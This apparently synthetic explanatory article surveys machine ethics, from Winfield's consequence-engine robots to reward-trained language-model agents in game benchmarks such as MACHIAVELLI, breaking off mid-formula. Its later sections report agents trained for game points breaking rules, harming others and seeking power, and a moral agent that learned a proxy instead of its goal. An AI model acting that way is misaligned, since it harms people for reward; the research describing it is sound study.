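# Minimal machine morality: learning right and wrong from the consequences of actions

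## What it would mean for a machine to learn a minimal morality

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give computers and robots some capacity to make moral decisions. Many proposals start from a list of rules or from a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Examples of such theories are utilitarianism (the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) and Kantian ethics (people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow). Another kind of proposal starts from experience. A machine can observe what follows from its actions, such as a door opening, a patient falling or somebody crying out. Perhaps it could learn from such observations a minimal morality, which is a small core of moral competence, chiefly not harming others, that does not presuppose a complete moral theory.

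One reason to have a machine learn morality is that fixed rules have problems. The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's stories, and the first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Moor observes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that this law, taken literally, might oblige a household robot to roam the world protecting strangers. It might also oblige a robot assistant to obstruct its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. More rules help only in cases that somebody has thought of. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) call the result "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers predicted. They doubt that designers can predict enough, because hundreds of people in different companies build the parts of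 a complex machine, and none of them may understand how the whole will respond to new inputs.

Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, so a designer cannot simply replace the list of rules with the correct theory and let the machine work out the cases. D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which specialists in ethics tended to favour deontology, the family of theories on which an act can be wrong even if it has the best consequences. Among the surveyed philosophers as a whole, virtue ethics, which starts from good character, came out ahead. People outside philosophy disagree about moral matters at least as much. If a machine needed the correct theory before it could avoid running people over, its designers would have to wait a long time for these disagreements to be settled.

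### Top-down and bottom-up approaches

The philosopher Colin Allen began his work on the subject by asking whether Kant's or Bentham's ethics could be computed. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled that this inquiry became what he and Wendell Wallach called the "top down" approach in their book *Moral Machines*, in which people give the machine moral principles and the machine applies them to each case.

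Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, defends a design of this kind. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are the best available, judged impartially. He thinks it suits machines because it turns a moral question into a calculation. In his example, a car on a crowded motorway is about to hit an autonomous vehicle carrying five people. A second autonomous vehicle, carrying one person, drives itself off the road so that the vehicle carrying five can swerve into its lane. The two autonomous vehicles agree on this within seconds because they share the same moral theory. He argues that a machine following Kantian rules would have no way to rank two that conflicted, and might stall when it urgently needed to act.

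Allen and colleagues point out that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so a machine cannot calculate them all. Della Foresta replies that people manage without omniscience and that a machine could use shortcuts too, such as giving most weight to its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. That makes the calculation finite, but somebody has to decide where the cutoff falls, and a serious harm may lie just past it.

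A bottom-up design lets the machine acquire moral judgement from experience or examples. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, quoted in Skills4Good AI's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines*, describes an environment in which an agent tries out courses of action and receives rewards for morally praiseworthy behaviour, much as a child might. The case for this design gets stronger as the machine gains more freedom to act. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's work gives the example of a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication. Designers can foresee that situation and program a response to it as long as the robot can do and notice only a little. Once it can do and notice more, they can no longer predict everything it will face.

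Della Foresta considers two bottom-up methods and finds both unready. One is simulated evolution, in which programs play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma (each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray) and the successful programs supply the next generation. The other is training on cases, as when Marcello Guarini taught neural networks to sort actions into permissible and impermissible. Della Foresta writes that neither method has produced anything like a foundational ethical theory, but this objection has much less force against a project that sets out to do without one. He also worries that machines that learn this way would be unpredictable, which is harder to dismiss. Allen and colleagues share this worry because the model for moral learning is childhood, which does not reliably produce moral adults. Some designers therefore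 build hybrids that combine learning with fixed rules.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

How a machine uses its morality when it acts is a separate question from whether that morality came from its designers or from training. Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots of a possible collision with the ground or another plane, and a cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount. The cash machine behaves honestly but has no internal representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds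 of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) argued that full agents were too high a target for now, and that anyone who settled for implicit agents was "content with too little". Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the scheme's value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

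Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The roboticist Alan Winfield describes a borderline case in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). His robot simulates each action open to it, estimates the consequences, and then chooses using rules for minimising harm. Winfield classes it as an explicit ethical agent because it reasons about outcomes before acting. Yet he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because programmers wrote its harm rules, it must follow them, and it cannot justify a choice afterwards. The explicit label seems generous, since the robot's predictions adapt to the situation but its standard of harm is as fixed as the cash machine's.

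Moor expected that an explicit agent might get its ethical knowledge from a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm as well as from a programmer's script, so a bottom-up machine can be explicit, though it need not be. Suppose that a robot has received a penalty each time it bumped into people in a certain corridor, and now avoids the corridor. If nothing inside it represents a person or an injury, it has acquired a reflex of the kind that engineers install in aircraft. It will keep avoiding the corridor even when nobody is there, and it may knock people over somewhere else.

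### Three senses of "minimal"

In writing about machine morality, "minimal" can describe a machine's safety features, the ethical assumptions behind its design, or the moral content it ends up with.

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle applied the phrase "minimal machine morality" to safety features, such as a hot iron that switches itself off after a while. He argued that the iron has this morality because preventing harm is one of morality's main functions, and that robots must have at least as much. He thought this would not be enough for robots that make autonomous decisions, because such decisions go beyond preprogrammed responses, and he proposed that robots learn the norms of the communities they work in. Allen and colleagues had made a similar point with a toaster. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, and people need not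 blame an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance, but the lack of blame does not help the people it injures. To keep harm low, the system has to detect the possible harmful consequences of its actions and choose accordingly.

A design is minimal if its designers put in few ethical assumptions and leave the rest to learning. It can have very few, but it is hard to see how it could have none. For example, designers who decide to penalize a robot when a patient cries out have already assumed that cries are a sign of something bad.

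"Minimal" can also describe how little a machine's morality covers. "Do not harm others" is a small morality compared with one that includes promises, fairness, gratitude and the distribution of wealth. But a narrow morality can still rest on many assumptions. If engineers listed ten thousand forbidden injuries by hand, the robot's morality would be narrow but would depend on ten thousand of their decisions. A system that learned its values from a library of human writing would have a very broad morality, even though its designers had made few moral decisions about particular cases.

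One argument for keeping a machine's morality minimal is that a larger one may not make anybody safer. D'Alessandro distinguishes moral alignment, in which rules with a good claim to be called moral guide a system's behaviour, from safety, in which the system does not unduly harm or endanger people. He imagines a consequentialist AI that sacrifices many human test subjects because the expected benefits are larger, which conforms to a moral theory but is plainly unsafe. He also imagines a dishonest and abusive chatbot that does little damage because it can reach only a few researchers, who know not to take its insults seriously. When the possible harm is catastrophic, he would put safety first. He limits his definition of safety to undue harm because every action contributes to some harm somewhere, so a ban on all harm might permit no action. An instruction not to harm therefore leaves much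 to be settled, including which harms are undue.

Philosophers draw a related contrast between minimalist and maximalist value alignment, where value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in keeping with human values. Minimalist alignment means tying a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes, while maximalist alignment means tying it to the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. A system could be safe and reliable enough to meet the minimalist standard and still fall well short of what people most want from it. Minimal morality is minimalist in this sense, but it adds the claim that a machine can acquire its restraint largely by learning what its actions do.

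### The parts of a learning agent

A machine that learns from the results of its actions usually does so through reinforcement learning. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as where a robot is, who is in the corridor and which doors are blocked. An action is something the machine, called the agent, can do in that state, such as turning left or waiting. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number that can be negative. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to increase total reward over time, so the agent can learn to accept a low reward now to get higher ones later.

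Some agents also have a world model, a learned or built-in representation of how the world changes when they act. Given a state and a possible action, the model predicts the next state, or several possible next states with a probability for each. Winfield's simulator is a built-in world model. An agent can learn a policy without a world model, as the robot that avoids the corridor does, but then it cannot predict what would happen if it tried something new.

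An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions also needs an evaluation, meaning numbers or rankings by which it treats some states as better than others. Learning which consequences follow from an action is therefore separate from learning which of them are bad, and a machine can do either without the other. Suppose two robots have the same accurate world model, and both predict that taking a certain route will knock a patient down one time in five. The first takes the route because its evaluation counts only speed, while the second goes around because its evaluation also counts falls. Further observation of the corridor would not correct the first robot, because its predictions about the corridor are already accurate. More observation would help a robot that has a sound evaluation but a poor model, and hurts people because it fails to predict falls. Whether any amount of observation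 could also supply an evaluation is an old philosophical question about the gap between facts and values.

### A hospital robot with three routes

Hospitals were already using robot couriers when Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006, and an imaginary one makes a convenient test case. It has to deliver medicine to a ward and can take any of three routes.

Route A takes 2 minutes and runs through a busy corridor, where the robot has a 20% chance of knocking a patient down. Route B takes 3 minutes, but the robot must leave a trolley across a fire door to use it. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fire breaks out meanwhile, and with the door blocked the fire would kill ten people. Route C takes 5 minutes and harms nobody.

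The robot needs a common unit to compare the routes. For illustration only, let a fall count as 100 minutes of delay and a death as 10,000. The expected harm of a risk is its probability multiplied by its size, so the fall on route A adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 minutes, and the fire on route B adds 0.0001 × 10 × 10,000 = 10 minutes.

| Route | Travel time | Expected cost of the risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
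| A | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robot's choice depends on how much of the table's information it has. If it evaluates only travel time, it takes route A. If it has learned about falls and that they are bad, but has never connected a parked trolley with a fire, it compares 22, 3 and 5 and takes route B. It takes route C only if it accounts for both risks. The robot that takes route B is morally better than the first by any ordinary measure, but it has replaced the risk of a bruised patient with a risk of ten deaths that it will almost certainly never witness.

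The weights are stipulated rather than learned by the robot, and anyone may contest them. Route C beats route A only if a fall counts as more than 15 minutes, and it beats route B only if a death counts as more than 2,000 minutes. The chosen weights are well above both thresholds. The arithmetic also treats ten deaths as exactly ten times as bad as one, and a small chance of a disaster as interchangeable with a short delay that is certain. Some people would reject the exercise altogether because they believe no number of minutes saved can make up for a death.

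## Predicting what an action will do

An agent that avoids harm by looking ahead needs a way to try out an action without carrying it out. One solution is to give the agent an internal simulator, so it can predict the results of each possible action from the present situation and compare them. Winfield calls a device that does this a consequence engine. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave one to a small wheeled robot and tested whether it could keep other robots, standing in for people, out of a hole.

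### The consequence engine

A tracking system gives the engine the position and direction of the robot and of anything else that moves. The engine then loops through the robot's possible next actions, and for each one the simulator plays out the next few seconds for the robot and everybody nearby. An evaluator turns each simulated result into a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with perhaps 4 for a low-speed collision. Once every action has a score, a final layer of rules compares the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

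In Winfield and colleagues' example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

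If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that leaves the person least unsafe, which here is the collision. The rule gives the person absolute priority, so the robot would still have to collide even if the collision had scored 10 for the robot and 9 for the person.

On Robohub, Winfield describes the engine as a governor that rules out actions. In the hole example, the rule leaves only one action, so ruling out the others determines what the robot does.

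### Rescuing one robot, or two

The team tested the engine in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a square with 60 cm sides that existed only in the data sent to the robot with the engine. The team called this robot A, after Asimov. A second robot, H, stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but it could not detect the hole.

The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time. A's engine restarted every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each cycle. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds, so the engine could test about 30 actions per cycle, each a movement to a point on a 6 by 5 grid around the hole and A's goal. Points near the goal normally scored best, but when the simulation showed H in danger, a stronger term in the score favoured points near H.

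On its own, A always avoided the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its course and drove into H's path. H swerved to avoid a collision, and A went on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that this worked in all cases but do not say how many runs they made. A's simulator assumed that H would keep a constant speed and direction. H did not quite do so, but the frequent restarts corrected the error as A got closer.

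The team then added a second endangered robot, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014). That is 22 rescues out of a possible 66. Winfield thought there was clearly time to save one, so a robot that picked one at random and kept going would probably have managed at least 33.

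In videos of the failed runs, A set off towards one robot, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither. H and H2 were in equal danger, so A's scores did not favour either. Every half second the engine compared the options again, with no memory of its previous choice, and a small shift in position could change which option scored higher. The successful runs depended on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A saved that one.

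Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a reasonable concern about how to choose whom to save, but a weaker reason to let the robot keep turning back, since hardly any moral theory would recommend saving neither. A reader commented under Winfield's post that the robots in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* break exact ties at random and then stick to the choice.

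### A later version that takes orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) applied the idea to humanoid NAO robots. They put the simulator and evaluator in a separate "ethical layer", which checks the behaviour the controller proposes before the robot carries it out. Engineers can inspect this layer separately from the rest of the robot. The arena had two marked locations instead of a hole, and one of the locations counted as dangerous.

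About once a second, the robot infers where the stand-in for the human is going by checking which location its head points towards most directly. The robot can walk to either location or to one of three points along the stand-in's predicted path, but the program discards any point that the robot could not reach first. The simulator moves both robots in straight lines and assumes that they stop if they come within half a metre of each other. It then uses the predicted final distance *d* between the stand-in and the danger to calculate a safety score:

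*S* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

With *d* in metres, *S* is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm from it and 0.92 at 50 cm. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the shape of this curve arbitrarily and say that other values gave similar results. They use the same formula to score the robot's own safety.

The evaluator combines these scores into a single measure of how desirable each action is. If the stand-in would stop more than about 36 cm from the danger (a safety score above 0.75), this measure depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys any order it has received. Otherwise, only the stand-in's safety counts. The ethical layer enforces the most desirable action if its desirability is at least 0.2 higher than that of the next best.

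Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments. The robot kept away from the dangerous location when nobody else was at risk, but went there when ordered to. When the stand-in walked towards the danger, the robot intercepted it, although this brought the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in was. In the last experiment, the robot was ordered to go to the safe location while the stand-in walked towards the dangerous one. It first stopped the stand-in and then carried out the order.

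The required lead of 0.2 was meant to prevent needless switching between actions, but it did not always do so. When the team later tested the same program with two endangered stand-ins, the robot set off towards one and then switched to the other in three of five trials.

In all these experiments, the researchers programmed both the stand-in and the model that predicted its behaviour. The model's assumption that the stand-in would halt within half a metre of the robot was correct because they had programmed it to halt there. A person might instead walk around the robot or speed up. Interception was also easier because the robot could move at about 0.08 metres per second and the stand-in at only 0.03. The experiments are good evidence that a robot can turn correct predictions into protective action in real time, but poor evidence that it would predict people's behaviour correctly.

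Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the model of the human may be the hardest part to build. They expect a simple model to be enough for a robot with a narrow job. One of their examples is RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate a patient's comfort while lifting her out of bed.

### Working out the hospital routes

The hospital robot from the previous section can use the same kind of loop to choose among its three routes. Its world model has to supply the travel times and probabilities, while its evaluation supplies the sizes of the harms. As calculated earlier, minutes plus probability times harm comes to 22 for route A, 13 for B and 5 for C. If the model leaves out the fire, B falls to 3 and looks best.

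A robot whose model includes the fire can still make the same mistake as one whose model contains no fires. With ten deaths counted as 100,000 minutes, route B scores better than route C whenever the estimated chance of a fire is below 1 in 50,000. The true chance is 1 in 10,000, so a robot that underestimates it by a factor of more than five will choose route B and block the fire door.

Such a small probability is also hard to find by running a simulator that generates events at random. Running at 600 times real speed, the simulator would take 50 minutes to run the three-minute route 10,000 times, and on average only one of those runs would contain a fire. Engineers could store the probability as a number instead, but only if they had thought of fires.

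The robot could also use the same predictions to choose the action with the least bad worst case instead of the best expected result, an option the philosopher Jakob Stenseke points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). The two methods take about the same computing time but can differ greatly in moral terms. Both lead to route C. If C is closed, a robot using expected cost would choose B, at 13 against 22 for A. A robot using the worst-case method would choose A, because the worst result there is a fall (102 minutes), whereas the worst result on B is ten deaths (100,003 minutes).

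### Deciding which facts matter

The missing fire is an instance of the frame problem, here the difficulty of identifying which consequences of an action matter without working through all of them. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would not be enough to make a robot behave ethically, because the robot would still have to turn what it perceives into the morally relevant facts the reasoner needs, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. If those facts are wrong, perfect reasoning can still produce a wrong action.

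Briggs imagines a robot with a single moral rule: it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator tells it to knock down somebody else's red tower, and it refuses. The operator then positions it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans because nobody has told it that going straight would destroy the tower. Programmers can add this information, but then they also have to deal with cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples into it.

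Adding knowledge creates a different problem, which Briggs takes from a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The first robot in the story fails because it misses an obvious implication of its action. An improved second robot fails because it is busy deducing implications irrelevant to its task. The third fails because it is busy listing the irrelevant implications so that it can ignore them.

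A consequence engine would handle the towers of soda cans better than Briggs's robot did. It needs no special rule about driving into towers, because it simulates the collision however the operator words the command. With good enough physics, it would also predict one tower toppling into another. But a physics simulation does not represent who owns a tower or what a fire door is for. If it contains only shapes and movements, it would represent a trolley blocking a fire door only as a stationary object, so somebody must still decide to include fires and escape routes in the model.

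Somebody must also decide which actions to simulate. Vanderelst and Winfield cite research suggesting that people consider only two or three strategies at a time, and infer that a robot needs only a few. Simulating fewer actions saves computing time, but at least one of them has to be good. NAO robots can speak, but the actions in the four experiments did not include shouting a warning. The team later added this option, in which the robot called out "danger" and did not intervene if the stand-in replied that it had understood.

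People can also feed a robot false information on purpose. In another of Briggs's examples, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The robot believes this and knocks the tower down. The designers then make it trust its sensors over the operator, so the operator says that the owner has given the tower away, which no camera can check. Finally, the designers make the robot stop believing anybody who gives it an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who has mixed up two towers and wants to explain.

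Briggs concludes that a robot has to infer what people believe and intend. It could ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises the command would break it, and still wants the robot to go ahead. It would then have to judge whether the answers were honest. The hospital robot has the same problem if a visitor tells it that the fire door is permanently locked. If the robot believes the visitor, even an excellent simulator will predict that blocking the door does no harm.

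### The cost of looking further ahead

The 2014 robot could compare 30 actions because it looked only ten seconds ahead. With the same amount of computing, it could have simulated only one action five minutes ahead. The hospital robot has more time to decide. Its three routes take ten minutes in total, so at 600 times real time it could simulate each route once in a total of one second. The amount of computing needed becomes a serious problem when the robot has to consider combinations of actions.

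Stenseke starts with an agent that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the moral value of any plan's outcome. The agent may use each action at most once. With four actions, there are 15 possible plans if order makes no difference and 64 if it does. With ten actions, there are 1,023 and 9,864,100. At the 2014 robot's rate of 30 evaluations every half second, evaluating all 9,864,100 plans would take nearly two days.

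Real agents have no oracle and must work out the probable outcomes themselves. One way is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with probabilities attached. Calculating probabilities in an arbitrary network, whether exactly or approximately, is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case efficiently. Planning is harder still when the agent sees only part of its situation, as a robot in a hospital does. If such a plan has no time limit, finding the best one is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

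Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, gives the example of a robot called Benthamizer, which calculates every possible outcome before it acts. It produces a fair plan for a town's resources, but when a fire breaks out in the square, a robot with simple rules starts the evacuation while Benthamizer is still calculating. Stenseke concludes that nearly all the decision problems raised by moral theories are intractable, meaning that the computing time needed for an exact solution grows too fast as the problem gets larger. He thinks the same limits probably apply to people.

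Prediction can still be practical, because these results concern methods that must handle every case, including the worst. Small problems remain easy, and networks in which each event depends on only a few others can also be manageable. But a network simple enough to compute may leave out a connection that matters. If the hospital robot's model left out fires, the robot would need less computation, but it would choose route B.

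Foresight can slow a robot's movements as well as its decisions. Winfield's team also tested a robot that crossed a corridor while predicting how the other robots in it would move. According to Scientific American, the robot took 50 percent longer than when it went straight across without predicting.

### Learned world models

The robot in the 2014 experiments had a world model fixed in advance, so it could not respond to changes in its environment. An agent can instead estimate from experience the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Winfield and colleagues mention an early example, a four-legged robot that learned a model of its body, but not of its surroundings, and could learn a new body model after damage.

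Learning can spare engineers some of the work of listing facts. A model trained on records of hospital corridors might learn that patients with walking frames turn slowly, even if no engineer had thought of it. However, an agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* notes that this is a problem wherever some actions could be catastrophic. Every learning method also relies on assumptions about how new situations will resemble old ones, and those assumptions may not hold in a particular hospital.

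By 2025, large learned models performed far better than any theory could explain. Stenseke writes that most advanced models have no mathematical guarantee of performance, so the evidence about them comes from tests. He cites research in which large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, solved theory-of-mind tasks. These tasks require working out what someone else believes or intends, the ability Briggs thought a moral robot would need. In place of this ability, the 2014 robot had only the crude assumption that H would keep moving in a straight line.

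Success on theory-of-mind tasks is weak evidence that a model can predict whether a particular patient will step aside for a robot, because a written task supplies the relevant facts and a robot in a corridor has to find them. A more direct test would compare the model's predictions with what patients do. If a model correctly estimates a 20% risk of a fall on route A, 100 trips should lead to about 20 falls, but no hospital would allow that test. Engineers would have to rely on near misses, existing accident records or trials with volunteers, who may be much better than patients at getting out of a robot's way because they expect it.

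## Rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones

Winfield's robots scored danger on a scale that programmers had written for them. A designer can instead put a moral term into the reward and let the agent find out by trial and error which actions earn it. The simplest way is to add the moral term to the reward for the task:

*R* = *R*(task) + *w* × *R*(moral)

The weight *w* sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of moral reward. If the hospital robot loses 1 point per minute and 100 per fall, as in the earlier comparison of routes, it loses an average of 22 points in the busy corridor and 5 on the slow, safe route, so training moves its policy towards the slow route. The robot can learn this without representing a patient or an injury.

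### Four rewards for one game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used moral rewards to train a large language model that makes decisions in a game. Developers usually shape a language model's values through human feedback, by having raters compare its outputs and then rewarding outputs like the ones the raters preferred. Tennant and colleagues object that this leaves the values implicit, so nobody can inspect them, and they wrote their own values as formulas instead.

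The model played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. The table gives the points for one round, with the model's points first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 4 (total 4) |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 (total 4) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

If the agent's reward is its own points, defection is the best choice in any single round, whatever the other player does. It earns the agent 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two agents with this reward end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The utilitarian reward is the total of both players' points, which makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. The total is 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 against a defector.

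The deontological reward ignores points and enforces a single norm against defecting on a player who has just cooperated. The agent loses 3 for breaking the norm and gets 0 for any other legal move. A mixed reward combines the agent's own points with the same penalty. Under the mixed reward, if the other player cooperated in the last round, defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1 when they cooperate again and 1 − 3 = −2 when they defect. Cooperating earns 3 or 0 in the same cases, so it is the better move in both. Any penalty above 1 would have had this effect. If the other player defected in the last round, no penalty applies and defecting is again the better move.

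Tennant and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, to play a prisoner's dilemma. It played mainly against Tit-for-Tat, a program that copies the other player's last move. Each training run had 1,000 episodes of five rounds, and the learning algorithm adjusted the model after every episode. The prompt listed the points for each outcome but called the moves "action1" and "action2" and left out the game's name, to keep the model from drawing on text about prisoner's dilemmas in its earlier training data. The model lost 6 points if it gave any other answer. The team ran each experiment five times.

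The agent rewarded for its own points learned to defect nearly every time. The utilitarian agent learned to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat, and the deontological agent almost always avoided defecting against a cooperator. The agent with the mixed reward cooperated and defected about equally often, but it also learned not to defect against cooperators. Results were similar when two learning models played each other, although the utilitarian and mixed agents defected slightly more.

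The selfish agent did badly even at earning points for itself. Over five rounds with a Tit-for-Tat player that starts by cooperating, constant cooperation earns 15 points and constant defection earns 8, because Tit-for-Tat answers each defection with another. The agent probably learned from each round's points separately, and so did not learn that defecting would lose it points in later rounds. Its behaviour therefore reflects short-sighted self-interest, and a selfish agent that planned ahead might have cooperated for its own benefit.

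The team also tried to make a model unlearn selfishness. They trained it for 500 episodes with its own points as the reward, then for another 500 with a moral reward. It became more cooperative, though not as cooperative during training as models given moral rewards throughout. In later tests it played similarly to those models. Unlearning here means that the model's priorities changed, though it could still defect.

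The model and the game stayed the same, and only the reward formula changed. An agent could not learn from the game alone that the other player's points ought to count, because the table of points is equally compatible with caring about them and with ignoring them. Tennant and colleagues decided, through their choice of reward, that those points should count or that betraying a cooperator is wrong, and the agent learned how to act on that decision.

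The choice also affects what the agent needs to observe. The deontological agent has to remember one previous move, while the utilitarian agent needs to know or reliably estimate the other player's points. In a game, the scoreboard shows those points. A hospital robot can count the minutes it loses, but it would need another source, perhaps the patient, to learn what the patient loses.

### How far the training carried over

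Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. The games differ in which combination of moves gives the highest combined score.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
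| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The deontological agent kept its norm almost perfectly in all of these games. The utilitarian agent cooperated essentially every time, whatever the payoffs were. In Chicken, that is the best policy against a random opponent, giving an average total of 4.5 compared with 2.5 for defecting. In Defective Coordination, cooperating gives an average total of 1 and defecting gives 4, so an agent trained to raise the joint total gave up three quarters of what it could have achieved. It seems to have learned to cooperate, which had always served the goal in training, without learning the goal itself. Tennant and colleagues offer this explanation, and add that the agent may have been unable to take its opponent's previous move into account.

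Other tests suggest that the models partly learned labels. When the team swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", each agent kept choosing its familiar word, so the selfish agent looked very moral and the moral agents looked worse. Given a choice between cleaning a shared flat and waiting for the flatmate to do it, with no points attached, the models chose closer to random but still leaned the way their training would suggest. Selfishness also carried over to a prompt that gave only an opponent's previous move and no payoffs, where the model rewarded for its own points defected against cooperators more often than chance.

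### Moral scores in text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) had already tried moral signals in much richer worlds than a table with four cells. Their paper, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used 25 text adventures from Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the morally significant events. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where attempted theft is 1, theft is 2 and murder is 3.

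The points awarded in the games were a poor guide to right and wrong. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent could earn points for gruesomely killing a lizard and get nothing for helping an old man.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the marks for evaluating agents, although in one of their methods the marks also guided the agent's choices. The method they proposed instead gives the agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on descriptions of conduct to tell acceptable from unacceptable. The agent itself learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action, which is the total reward it expects if it takes action *a* in state *s*. Whenever the conscience rates an action as immoral, it subtracts a penalty *γ*:

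*Q′*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *γ*

The penalty discourages immoral actions but does not rule them out. *Patronus*, Sagar's later project on the same games, uses a penalty of 10 to stay consistent with the original experiments. With that penalty, a theft worth 12 drops to 2, so the agent prefers an honest action worth 5. But a theft worth 20 drops only to 10, and the agent still prefers to steal. To prevent theft however large the reward, the designer would need a constraint that removed it from the agent's options. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the conscience reduced immoral behaviour throughout training without slowing the agents' progress in the games.

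MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, extended the idea to 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios. The player chooses actions from a list, and labels record how much each action increases the player's power, how much it reduces other characters' well-being, and whether it breaks rules against acts such as deception, stealing and killing. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games. In the last three columns, 100 is the level of an agent that chooses at random.

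| Agent | Game points | Rule violations | Harm to others' well-being | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, half weight | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Steered after training, full weight | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |

An agent trained only for points broke considerably more rules than one that played at random. Adding the conscience removed most of the difference and lowered the agent's score by about 7%, although it still broke slightly more rules than the random agent.

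The last two rows show Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which leaves the trained agent alone and intervenes when it chooses. Classifiers estimate which of the available actions would break a rule or do harm, and the program mixes their preferences with the agent's:

*π*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) *P*(game)(*a*) + *α* *P*(moral)(*a*)

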